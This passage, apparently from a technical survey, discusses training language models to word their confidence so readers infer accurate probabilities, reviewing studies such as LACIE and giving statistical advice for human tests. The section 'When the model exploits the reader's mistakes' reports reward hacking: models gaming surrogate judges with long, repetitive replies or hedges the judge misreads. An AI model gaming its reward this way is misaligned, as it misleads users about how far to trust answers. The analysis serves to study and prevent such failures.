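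Here $\pi_0$ is how often the starting model used each wording and $\pi$ is how often the trained model does. Suppose that, for claims that are true 60% of the time, the starting model was ten times as likely to use wording heard as 90% as wording heard as 60%. The rewards differ by 0.31, so the last factor is about 22, and the trained model uses the 60% wording 2.2 times as often as the 90% wording. It still overstates about 31% of these claims. If the overstated wording is heard as 70% instead, the factor is only 1.25, so training barely corrects ten-point errors.

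### Calibration on new questions

Band and colleagues compared the result with a version of Llama 2 7B that they had trained, also by reinforcement learning, only to give correct answers. The first number in each cell is accuracy and the second is ECE:

| Questions | Reader | Trained for correctness | Summaries only | Summaries, then reader reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Claude 2 | 63%, 0.367 | 61%, 0.166 | 65%, 0.108 |
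| TriviaQA | People | 60%, 0.404 | 57%, 0.163 | 60%, 0.116 |
| Jeopardy | Claude 2 | 64%, 0.359 | 62%, 0.162 | 66%, 0.088 |
| School and college science (SciQ) | Claude 2 | 56%, 0.439 | 55%, 0.313 | 57%, 0.213 |
| Biomedicine (BioASQ) | Claude 2 | 38%, 0.620 | 39%, 0.389 | 39%, 0.342 |
| Biographies | Claude 2 | 40%, 0.601 | 44%, 0.301 | 47%, 0.266 |

All the training questions came from TriviaQA, but the reader reward lowered expected calibration error (ECE) on every other question set too, without making answers less accurate. The model used a wide range of probabilities, so it did not get its low ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. On TriviaQA, it did about as well in one attempt as a system that wrote eight paragraphs and had Claude 2 summarize them for every request (ECE 0.112).

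Most of the improvement came from finetuning on summaries, before the simulated reader was involved. On TriviaQA, finetuning lowered ECE by 0.201, and the reader reward lowered it by another 0.058. The reward helped least on the two question sets that differed most from trivia. On biomedical questions, it reduced ECE by only 12%, and readers were still off by 34 points on average.

The comparison with unhedged answers also overstates the method's benefit. Band and colleagues counted an answer with no hedge as 100% confident, so the first model's ECE is its error rate. In the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues, people gave unhedged messages a 78% chance of being right. If readers had given every unhedged answer that same 78% here, the ECE on TriviaQA would have been 0.15, slightly better than with the summaries alone, though they couldn't have told right answers from wrong ones. The gain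 from the reader reward does not depend on this assumption, because both models in that comparison express confidence.

In the biographies, where Claude 2 checked every claim against Wikipedia, accuracy rose from 40% to 44% with the summaries alone. Band and colleagues attribute this to the model making less precise claims, which are easier to get right. A biography that says someone "won awards" is more likely to be correct than one that names the awards, but it tells the reader less.

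### What the human readers did

In the human test, crowdworkers read paragraphs that the three models wrote about 1,008 trivia questions, one per model for each question. They reported the probability of each paragraph's top answer and whether that answer was right.

The close agreement between people and Claude 2 in the table is encouraging, but it partly results from the study's design. The workers saw the correct answer, were told to interpret the paragraph literally, and practised on examples with numerical confidence. Fifteen of the 117 applicants passed two rounds of tests with unambiguous examples, and Band and colleagues later dropped five of them, whose judgments had come to agree poorly with Claude's. Even after this selection, the workers' probabilities for the final model correlated at only 0.63 with Claude's, compared with 0.89 between workers.

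The workers' task was thus closer to copying a probability from a text than to deciding how far to believe the text. The model usually gave its confidence in the relevant answer as a percentage, so in most cases they had little to interpret. For a question about elements with properties of both metals and nonmetals, it gave "metalloids" 70%, "semimetals" 20% and "semiconductors" 10%.

These results therefore don't show how much the method improves verbal hedges. Band and colleagues acknowledge that many of the confidence statements are fairly unambiguous, and leave ambiguous wording to future work. The biographies contain more verbal hedges, but no people judged them. Claude 2 did, using a table of ten phrases that put "likely" at 75% and "possible" at 30%. The table had no entry for "I believe", "I am confident" or "I am certain", which appear throughout the model's paragraphs.

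In the metalloid example, the model ends by saying it is sure there is a term for such elements, which the request had already implied. Training gave the model little reason to avoid such sentences, because each paragraph was scored on one question and hedges on other claims had no direct effect on the reward. A cleaner test would forbid percentages during training, score several claims in each paragraph, and fit the surrogate to how people interpret the words.

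### LACIE: a listener who accepts or rejects

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) uses a simpler judgment than naming a probability. A speaker model answers trivia questions in one or two sentences, and a listener model decides whether to accept each answer. Tone and supporting detail, as well as hedges, can influence the decision.

The speaker answered each of 10,000 TriviaQA questions ten times. The listener, Mistral 7B, gave each answer a probability of acceptance, and Stengel-Eskin and colleagues counted the answer as accepted if this was above 0.66, the median. They then compared answers to the same question in pairs, using this order of preference:

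| Rank | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Joint first | Right answer accepted; wrong answer rejected |
| Third | Right answer rejected |
| Last | Wrong answer accepted |

This gave 13,785 pairs, and preference optimization shifted the speaker toward the better answer in each.

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues prompted the listener to "pretend you know nothing about the world" so that it wouldn't judge the facts. This didn't work well, especially when the speaker and listener were the same model, in which case the listener accepted most of the answers. They therefore replaced the answer with a placeholder, so that the listener would judge only how the speaker had phrased it. The placeholder replaces only exact matches, however, so a listener could still recognize the answer from supporting details.

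Because of the order of preference, a fifth of the pairs rank a wrong answer above a right one when the listener rejected both. Such pairs teach the model to be wrong when it sounds unsure. The log score causes a similar problem when the model also chooses the answer. The damage seems to have been small. When the trained Mistral 7B gave an answer, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 59% before training.

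### Fewer wrong answers accepted

The human test used 100 questions. Five crowdworkers played a trivia game in which a teammate proposed answers, and accepted or rejected each one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues left out questions to which a worker already knew the answer:

| | Original Mistral 7B | After LACIE |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
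| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. Their decisions were correct 69% of the time, up from 52%. Unlike the workers who read Band and colleagues' paragraphs, these people didn't see the correct answer, so the test is closer to ordinary use. But the test is small and covers only one of the three speaker models.

Some of the improvement may come from the model declining to answer. On a larger set of questions, the share of responses without an answer rose from 1% to 25%, although every training example contained an answer. A reader can easily reject "I don't know", but loses guesses that could have been useful. The original model correctly answered 33% of the questions that the trained model declined, and for Llama 3 70B the figure was 47%.

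The model also learned to sound more authoritative when it was right. It told one reader that it was 100% confident that the attack on Pearl Harbor happened in December, and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that users may find this off-putting. It also shows that rewarding a model for being believed can affect its politeness as well as its hedging.

### Why one threshold doesn't teach a scale

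In LACIE's preference order, all that matters is which side of 0.66 an answer falls on. The effect is easiest to see with points. In the human test, players gained 1 point for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, and lost 1 for accepting a wrong answer and 0.5 for rejecting a right one. If an answer is right with probability $p$, the averages are:

$$\text{accepted: } p-(1-p)=2p-1\qquad\text{rejected: } (1-p)-0.5p=1-1.5p$$

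The two are equal at $p\approx 57\%$. Above that, the model should sound acceptable, and below it, unacceptable. How far above the line it sounds makes no difference to the points, although it does to the log score:

| Chance the answer is right | Heard as | Points | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70% | 0.20 | −0.70 |
| 60% | 95% | 0.20 | −1.23 |
| 95% | 70% | 0.90 | −0.40 |
| 95% | 95% | 0.90 | −0.20 |

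A model trained on the points is not rewarded for wording a 60% answer differently from a 95% one. A reader with more at stake needs to tell them apart, because they might act on the 95% answer but would want to check the 60% one. Someone who only has to accept or reject trivia answers may not need the distinction.

This weakness may not show up in results on simulated listeners. LACIE raised the listener's AUROC for Mistral 7B from 0.54 to 0.74, but a model could achieve the same gain with only two levels of confidence if it used them well. ECE improved less, from 0.15 to 0.12.

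Using listeners with many different thresholds would solve the problem. Suppose a listener accepts answers heard as more than $t$, and that accepting a wrong answer costs this listener $t$ while rejecting a right one costs $1-t$. If the wording is heard as $q$, the average cost over all thresholds from 0 to 1 is:

$$\text{wrong answer: }\int_0^q t\,dt=\frac{q^2}{2}\qquad\qquad \text{right answer: }\int_q^1(1-t)\,dt=\frac{(1-q)^2}{2}$$

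This is half the Brier score, a proper scoring rule. Accept-or-reject decisions can therefore teach a model a graded scale, as long as the simulated listeners range from trusting to cautious and the reward reflects how much each kind of mistake harms them.

### When the model exploits the reader's mistakes

Training pushes the model toward any text that the surrogate reader scores highly, including text it misjudges. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) reports this problem with a small judge model, Qwen2.5 3B. The model being trained learned to write very long replies, repeat earlier turns word for word, and offer several alternative replies in parentheses. Filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks but led to others. All the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger judge that was not used in training.

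For hedges, the danger depends on the kind of mistake the surrogate makes. Suppose it taksome phrase to mean 60% when people take it to mean 85%. For claims that are true 60% of the time, the phrase scores −0.67, the same as a phrase that both the surrogate and people take to mean 60%. Training therefore neither favors nor discourages the misread phrase.

A surrogate that recognizes true claims creates a much stronger incentive. With the 50-point gap that Belem and colleagues found for "possible", it might hear 85% when a claim is true and 35% when it is false. The word then earns:

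$$0.6\ln 0.85+0.4\ln 0.65\approx -0.27$$

No honest wording can earn more than −0.67 if all 60% claims look alike to the model, so training will favour "possible".

A developer can also compute the log score of the model's corrected confidence on the same questions. If the reward from the simulated reader climbs well above that score, the reader is probably using its own knowledge. The developer should recompute the confidence as training goes on, because the reward can also rise if the model gets better at judging its answers.

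Language models can also be biased against hedges when they act as readers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had models review different versions of the same scientific papers, and they consistently gave lower scores to versions with more hedges. A surrogate that is asked whether an answer is good could therefore give lower scores to answers that hedge for good reason. Asking it only for the probability that the claim is true reduces this risk.

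Some evidence suggests that neither of the 2024 systems relied heavily on such mistakes. Calibration error for Band and colleagues' model was nearly the same with human readers as with Claude 2, although the choice of workers favoured agreement. In LACIE, the same Mistral 7B listener judged answers during training and in the automatic tests, so only the human test was independent. That listener was too harsh. After training, it rejected many more right answers than before, while people rejected only one more.

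### Readers who set aside what they know

Both systems used simulated readers instructed to ignore their own knowledge, but real readers use what they know. In the earlier example, real readers who think a claim has a 10% chance of being true hear "likely" and infer about 43%. A simulated reader that ignores its own knowledge infers 75%. If such claims are true 75% of the time, the model gets the best possible reward even though these real readers' estimates are about 32 points too low.

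The responses of a surrogate with ordinary background beliefs would reveal the problem, and the model could get a higher reward by using a hedge that expresses more confidence. That would help sceptical readers but mislead those with no prior view. Giving a reason for the surprising claim is better because it gives sceptics grounds to change their minds without overstating the probability to everyone else. Training would encourage this only if the surrogate responds more to good reasons than to bad ones, and Steyvers and colleagues found that people's confidence rises with longer explanations whether or not the answer is right.

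### Readers fitted to people's decisions

The models in both experiments are now obsolete, and a direct repeat of either on a current model is hard to find, but researchers have applied the idea to other kinds of text. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) applies a method much like LACIE's to image descriptions, using simulated games between a speaker and a listener to produce preference pairs. *Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes scoring a model's explanation of its own behaviour by how well an outside simulator can predict the model's behaviour from it.

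In the closest recent work, *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.6 27B to help people judge whether a person or an AI wrote a short text. The model could not give a verdict and could only point out features, in sentences that begin with "Look for".

To build the simulated reader, Shu and colleagues collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who read explanations from models without this training. The volunteers were right 51.3% of the time, about the same as guessing. The researchers then trained five small networks to predict people's decisions from Qwen's internal representation of the text and explanation. On new texts, the networks correctly predicted 71% of individual decisions. The reward was based on the logarithm of the predicted chance that a person would decide correctly.

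In a new experiment with 693 people, Shu and colleagues compared the result with other ways of training the same model:

| Training | People's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Surrogate fitted to human decisions | 63.7% |
| Surrogate fitted to decisions by a model posing as a person | 55.1% |
| Preferences of a model acting as judge | 51.0% |

The first two rows have the same method and number of decisions, so the difference of almost 9 points is good evidence for collecting data from people. The model posing as a person was right 76.4% of the time, far more often than real people, so a surrogate based on its decisions could learn little about which explanations help someone who couldn't decide correctly without them.

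A developer would need to change the reward before using it for hedges. If the model is 60% sure that a text came from an AI, the log reward is highest when 60% of people decide "AI" and 40% decide "human". Those people would be right 52% of the time, but they would be right 60% of the time if they all chose "AI". Shu and colleagues say future work should compare the log reward with rewarding accuracy directly.

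Yes-or-no decisions also don't distinguish a group that splits 60 to 40 from one in which each person infers a 60% probability, so for hedges, volunteers would have to give a probability for each answer. Shu and colleagues collected their yes-or-no decisions in four months from unpaid visitors to a public research website, so collecting human readings on that scale looks feasible.

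## Testing the trained model on people

Human tests of the two reader-trained models from 2024 didn't show whether people decode verbal hedges correctly. Readers who tested the model by Band and colleagues mostly copied percentages, and those who tested LACIE only accepted or rejected answers. In a better test, people would read answers they can't judge for themselves, estimate how likely each one is to be right, and decide whether to rely on it.

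### Readers and questions

The readers should resemble the people who will use the model in language, variety of English and knowledge of the subject. The developer also has to screen out careless readers but keep those who interpret hedges unusually. Band and colleagues dropped workers who often disagreed with Claude, which can remove readers who would reveal a problem. It is safer to check attention by asking about something other than the hedge, such as which city the answer named.

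Readers who already know the answer will report their own knowledge rather than how they interpreted the AI's confidence. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, ruled this out. They had 200 people watch coloured dots move for one second, then showed them an AI's claim about which colour had the most dots, with a confidence percentage, and asked whether the AI was right. The colours always had equal numbers of dots, so only the percentage could help people judge the claim.

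For factual questions, the developer can have a separate group answer without the model and drop any question that many of them get right. Telling readers to ignore what they know, as Band and colleagues did, is weaker because nobody can check whether readers comply. A second, smaller set of everyday questions would show how the hedges work on readers who already have beliefs about the answers.

The test must also keep the model's natural mix of right and wrong answers. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* gave each participant four correct and four incorrect answers, which is reasonable for comparing displays but would distort a test of calibration. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, both overall and when it uses a certain hedge. If the tester picks equal numbers of right and wrong answers, only half of the answers with that hedge will be right, and readers who correctly infer 80% will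 seem 30 points too trusting. The tester can still pick equal numbers of answers for each hedge, as long as they pick at random from all the answers with that hedge.

### Asking for the probability

The simplest method is to ask "How likely is it that this answer is correct?" and give readers a slider from 0 to 100 with no starting position. The question should avoid the word "confidence" because the people Warren and colleagues interviewed understood it in several ways. Readers should respond before they learn whether the answer was right.

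Readers have little reason to think hard when they answer on a slider, but a bet can give them one. The reader states the probability that the model's answer is right, and a computer draws a random number from 0 to 100. If the number is higher than the reader's, the reader gets a lottery ticket with that percentage chance of winning £1. Otherwise, the reader wins £1 if the model's answer is right. Someone who believes the chance is 70% does best by saying so. If they said 90% and the computer drew 80, they would be betting on an answer they think has a 70% chance of being right, instead of holding a ticket with an 80% chance of winning. The rules take some explaining, so a developer might use the bet with a small group to check that the slider gives similar averages.

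Asking people to choose between relying on an answer and checking it is closest to ordinary use, but their choice doesn't show how likely they think the answer is to be right. Li and Steyvers measured perceived accuracy by how often people judged the AI correct. If everyone thought an answer had a 60% chance of being right, everyone would say "correct", and its perceived accuracy would be 100%. The test therefore needs both a probability slider and a decision, as in the puzzle study by Poelitz and colleagues.

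### Comparison groups

Each reader should see only one version of the answers, because someone who has seen hedges may take a missing one as reassurance. Five versions cover the main comparisons:

| Version | What readers see | What comparing it with the trained model shows |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Its answers as written | – |
| No hedge | The same answers without hedges | Whether the hedges affect readers at all |
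| Shuffled hedges | The same hedges, moved at random to other answers | Whether it matters which answers have which hedge |
| Numbers | The same answers with percentages instead of hedges | What readers lose by getting words |
| Original model | Answers from before training | Whether training helped |

The most important control is a version with the same hedges shuffled randomly among the answers. Even randomly placed hedges can make people more accurate, so doing better with hedged answers than with unhedged ones doesn't prove that readers decoded anything. Shuffling keeps the number and mix of hedges the same, so any advantage over the shuffled version must come from putting the hedges on the right answers.

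The version with numbers is a useful comparison but not a perfect standard. Li and Steyvers estimated that, before any feedback, their participants treated a stated 50% as about 65%.

Answers should be about the same length in every version, since longer explanations make readers more confident. Poelitz and colleagues kept the average lengths of their three versions with descriptions within about two words of each other.

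### What to keep out of training

The test should use readers who supplied no ratings for the surrogate reader, and it should include some hedges for which the surrogate had no ratings. If the trained model starts using one of these hedges, the new readers' responses will show whether the surrogate correctly predicted how people interpret it.

Some whole topics should also be kept out of training and saved for testing, because different questions can share a source. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, describes an accidental overlap in a set of mathematics problems with easier and harder versions, which Qiu had first split in two separately at each level of difficulty. The first part drew on roughly 35 original questions, and between 28 and 37 of them also appeared in the second part at another level. Similarly, a developer who trains on "Who designed the Calder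 Point lighthouse?" should not test on "When did Ellen Marsh design the Calder Point lighthouse?"

### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How far are readers' estimates from the truth? | Reader ECE |
| Which hedges do readers misread? | Inferred probability and share right, for each hedge |
| Can readers tell right answers from wrong ones? | AUROC of readers' estimates |
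| Do readers make good choices? | Cost of their decisions |

The developer should calculate reader ECE from individual estimates, because averaging the estimates for each hedge first would hide disagreement over words like "possible". But this ECE can't reach zero when readers disagree. If estimates for "likely" have a standard deviation of 10 points, readers would be off by about 8 points on average even if the model always used the word correctly. Reporting the ECE from averaged estimates as well separates the model's errors from disagreement between readers.

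The table for each hedge should also show results separately by topic. Warren and colleagues found that people rated medical answers as less accurate than gardening or mathematics answers, whatever kind of confidence or source information came with them. A hedge that readers decode correctly on average could therefore leave them too doubtful of medical answers.

AUROC is best calculated separately for each reader and then averaged, because a reader who gives high numbers to everything may still rank the answers well. Poelitz and colleagues apply the same idea to decisions by subtracting the rate at which readers accept wrong answers from the rate at which they accept right ones.

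An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. Three models each give 100 answers, 60 of them right. One model uses the same hedge on every answer, and the other two use a strong hedge on 50 answers and a weak one on the rest. Checking an answer takes 5 minutes and always catches an error. In one situation, relying on a wrong answer wastes 20 minutes, so readers should check any answer with less than a 75% chance of being right. In the other, it wastes 10 minutes, and the threshold is 50%.

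| | One hedge | Two hedges, misread | Two hedges, read correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readers infer | 60% | 95% and 70% | 90% and 30% |
| Share right | 60% | 90% and 30% | 90% and 30% |
| Reader ECE | 0 | 22.5 points | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Minutes lost, errors waste 20 | 500 | 350 | 350 |
| Minutes lost, errors waste 10 | 400 | 400 | 300 |

The model with one hedge has perfect ECE but does not separate correct answers from wrong ones. The model with misread hedges has very poor ECE, yet when each error wastes 20 minutes, its readers do as well as those who read the hedges correctly, because both groups rely on answers with the strong hedge and check answers with the weak one. When each error wastes only 10 minutes, readers who infer 70% from the weak hedge stop checking those answers and lose 100 minutes as a result. The developer should therefore test readers' decisions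 at several levels of stakes.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance (2024)* divides such losses into two parts. Reliance loss comes from relying on the AI too much or too little, and discrimination loss comes from relying on it in the wrong cases. Those 100 minutes are all reliance loss, because readers rely on every answer when they should rely on half. Readers who checked 50 answers at random would rely on the right number of answers but lose 450 minutes, and the extra 150 would all be discrimination loss. A developer can reduce reliance loss by choosing hedges that convey different probabilities. Reducing discrimination loss requires a better confidence signal, or hedges that readers can tell apart more easily.

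### How many answers to test

Suppose answers with a certain hedge are right 70% of the time. If the developer tests $n$ of them, the 95% margin of error is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.7\times0.3}{n}}$$

The margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 answers and about 4.5 with 400, so 100 answers are too few to tell whether readers who infer 75% are too trusting.

Small samples also inflate the measured ECE, because chance gaps in either direction count as errors. Even if the model were perfectly calibrated and every reader gave the ideal number, the measured ECE would be about 3.7 points with 100 answers per hedge and 1.8 with 400.

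The formula works poorly in small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with 100 questions and found that 95% intervals of this kind contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. If all 20 answers marked "almost certain" are right, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, one of the methods Bowyer et al. recommend, gives a more sensible range of 84% to 100%.

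Adding readers doesn't reduce the margin of error on the share of right answers. If ten people read each of 40 answers, the developer has 400 ratings, but the share is still based on 40 answers and has a margin of 14 points.

### Ratings from the same person

The probability that readers infer has a margin of error that depends on how many people took part. Someone who takes "likely" to mean 85% will probably give high numbers every time they see it, so their tenth rating adds little to the first nine. *GYROval (2026)*, a benchmark of cultural values in language models, explains that treating such repeated measurements as independent is a statistical error called pseudoreplication.

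Survey researchers adjust for it with the design effect. If each person gives $m$ ratings, the variance of the average grows by a factor of:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Here $\rho$ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from lasting differences between people. Every rating counts as independent if $\rho$ is 0, while all of one person's ratings count as a single rating if it is 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals (2024)* describes the same range between these extremes for questions that come in groups.

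Suppose 400 ratings of "likely" have a standard deviation of 15 points, and $\rho$ is 0.5:

| Readers | Ratings each | Design effect | Margin for the average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 points |
| 200 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.8 points |
| 40 | 10 | 5.5 | 3.4 points |

Forty readers who rate ten answers each provide only about as much information as 73 independent ratings. The margin of error for the gap between inferred probability and accuracy combines the margins for those two measures. With 400 answers, the gap's margin is about 4.8 points for 200 readers and 5.7 for 40.

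A practical plan for testing six hedges is to have 200 readers per version each rate 12 answers, two for each hedge, for a total of 2,400 answers. Poelitz and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour. At that rate, if 12 answers take 15 minutes, paying the readers would cost about £625 per version.

Taking several questions from the same source can widen the margin in the same way. In Qiu's mathematics test, the standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten. If the 400 "likely" answers came from 40 topics and $\rho$ within topics was 0.1, their margin would grow from 4.5 points to 6.2.

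The developer can estimate $\rho$ from the test itself, but this works badly with few readers or topics. With ten templates, the intervals Qiu computed by resampling whole templates contained the true score only 85% of the time instead of 95%. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum. With fewer, the developer can estimate $\rho$ from a pilot on other questions. When Qiu used a pilot estimate to widen the ordinary intervals, they contained the true score between 93% and 98% of the time for single attempts at each problem.

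Readers and questions both vary, so the final analysis should estimate both effects together. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, recommends explicit statistical models for this kind of problem.

### How the training fails

| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Blanket hedging | People accept fewer right answers as well as fewer wrong ones, and shuffled hedges work equally well |
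| Collapse to a few phrases | One or two hedges appear on most answers, and AUROC falls while ECE stays low |
| Hedges that track the topic | AUROC is good overall but near 0.5 within each topic |
| Success only with simulated readers | ECE is low for the surrogate and high for people |
| Lost accuracy | The model gives fewer right answers than before training |
| Drift after an update | A hedge's frequency or accuracy changes on the same questions |

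Evaluators can easily miss that a model's hedges depend only on the topic. Suppose a model is right on 90 of 100 geography questions and 50 of 100 chemistry questions, and it writes "very likely" on every geography answer and "about even" on every chemistry answer. If readers infer 90% and 50%, ECE is zero and the overall AUROC is 0.74, but the hedges don't help readers tell a right chemistry answer from a wrong one. Shuffling hedges only among answers on the same topic exposes the problem. Here the shuffle would change nothing, because all answers on a topic have the same hedge.

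A model's hedges can also change with the user's tone. Cerda-Mardini and colleagues cite research by Jackson and colleagues in which models explained probabilities less often when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. A developer can test for this by asking the same question in a calm tone and in a worried one. If the model's answer and confidence stay the same, the hedge should convey the same probability.

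If the trained model succeeds with a simulated reader but not with people, the developer should compare the simulated reader's estimate for each hedge with people's average estimate. A constant difference suggests that the simulated reader uses the scale differently, which is easy to correct. If the simulated reader separates right answers from wrong ones much better than people do, it is probably using its own knowledge of the facts.

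A model that declines some questions can seem more accurate while giving fewer right answers. Suppose the original model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right, while the trained model declines 25 and gets 48 of the other 75 right. Accuracy on answered questions has risen from 60% to 64%, but users get 12 fewer right answers. Band and colleagues counted a paragraph with no answer as wrong and fully confident, which is the harshest rule. It is clearer to report the number of right answers per 100 questions alongside the number of refusals.

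### Readers who learn the model's habits

People get better at interpreting a system as they use it, which can hide poor calibration. Li and Steyvers gave participants feedback after each of 50 rounds. With an overconfident AI, people judged its claims correctly 55% of the time in the first ten rounds and 87% in the last ten. With an AI that wasn't overconfident, they ended at 86%. A developer who tested only experienced users would have found almost no difference between the two AIs.

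When higher confidence meant that the AI was more likely to be wrong, 44% of participants failed to adapt, even though conditions were ideal for learning. Feedback was immediate, and the AI's behavior never changed.

In *I know what you're probably going to say*, Schuster and Degen found that brief exposure to one speaker's use of words like "might" and "probably" changed how listeners interpreted those words. *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions* reports that listeners can form separate expectations for different speakers, so someone who uses two chatbots may learn how each one uses these words.

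The main test should therefore use newcomers and give them no feedback, and the developer should check whether their estimates change between the first and last answers. A separate test over several weeks, in which users learn the outcomes, would show how quickly they correct any remaining errors.

Habits that readers learned from an earlier model can make an improved one temporarily harder to read. In Li and Steyvers's experiment, the best strategy was to trust the overconfident AI only when it stated more than 75% confidence, while the cutoff for the standard AI was 50%. By their figures, someone who switched to the standard AI but kept the old cutoff would accept only about 42% of its right answers, instead of 98%.

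### When to retest

A developer should retest after retraining the model, changing its system prompt, giving it a search tool, or offering it to a new audience or in a new language. A model's behavior can change unpredictably between versions. When Poelitz and colleagues replayed the same puzzle games, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and GPT-5.5 on 6.2%.

The developer can begin most retests without people, by running a private, fixed set of questions before and after the update and comparing how often each hedge appears and how often the answers containing it are right. With 400 separate answers per hedge in each run, the change in accuracy has a margin of error of about 6 points, so a fall from 70% to 60% would be clear but a fall to 66% would not. Earlier data on how people interpret the hedges remain usable if the new answers have similar wording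 and length, because the average meanings of common hedges change slowly. The developer needs to test with new readers if the update introduces new phrases, a new layout or much longer answers.

A fixed set of test questions won't reveal problems with questions that users have only recently begun to ask. NIST's *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (March 2026) describes a growing need to monitor systems in real-world settings as well as before release. For hedges, developers could fact-check a random sample of recent answers each month, if users have agreed to it. When an update changes what a hedge means, the developer should test both new and existing users, and tell existing users about the change.
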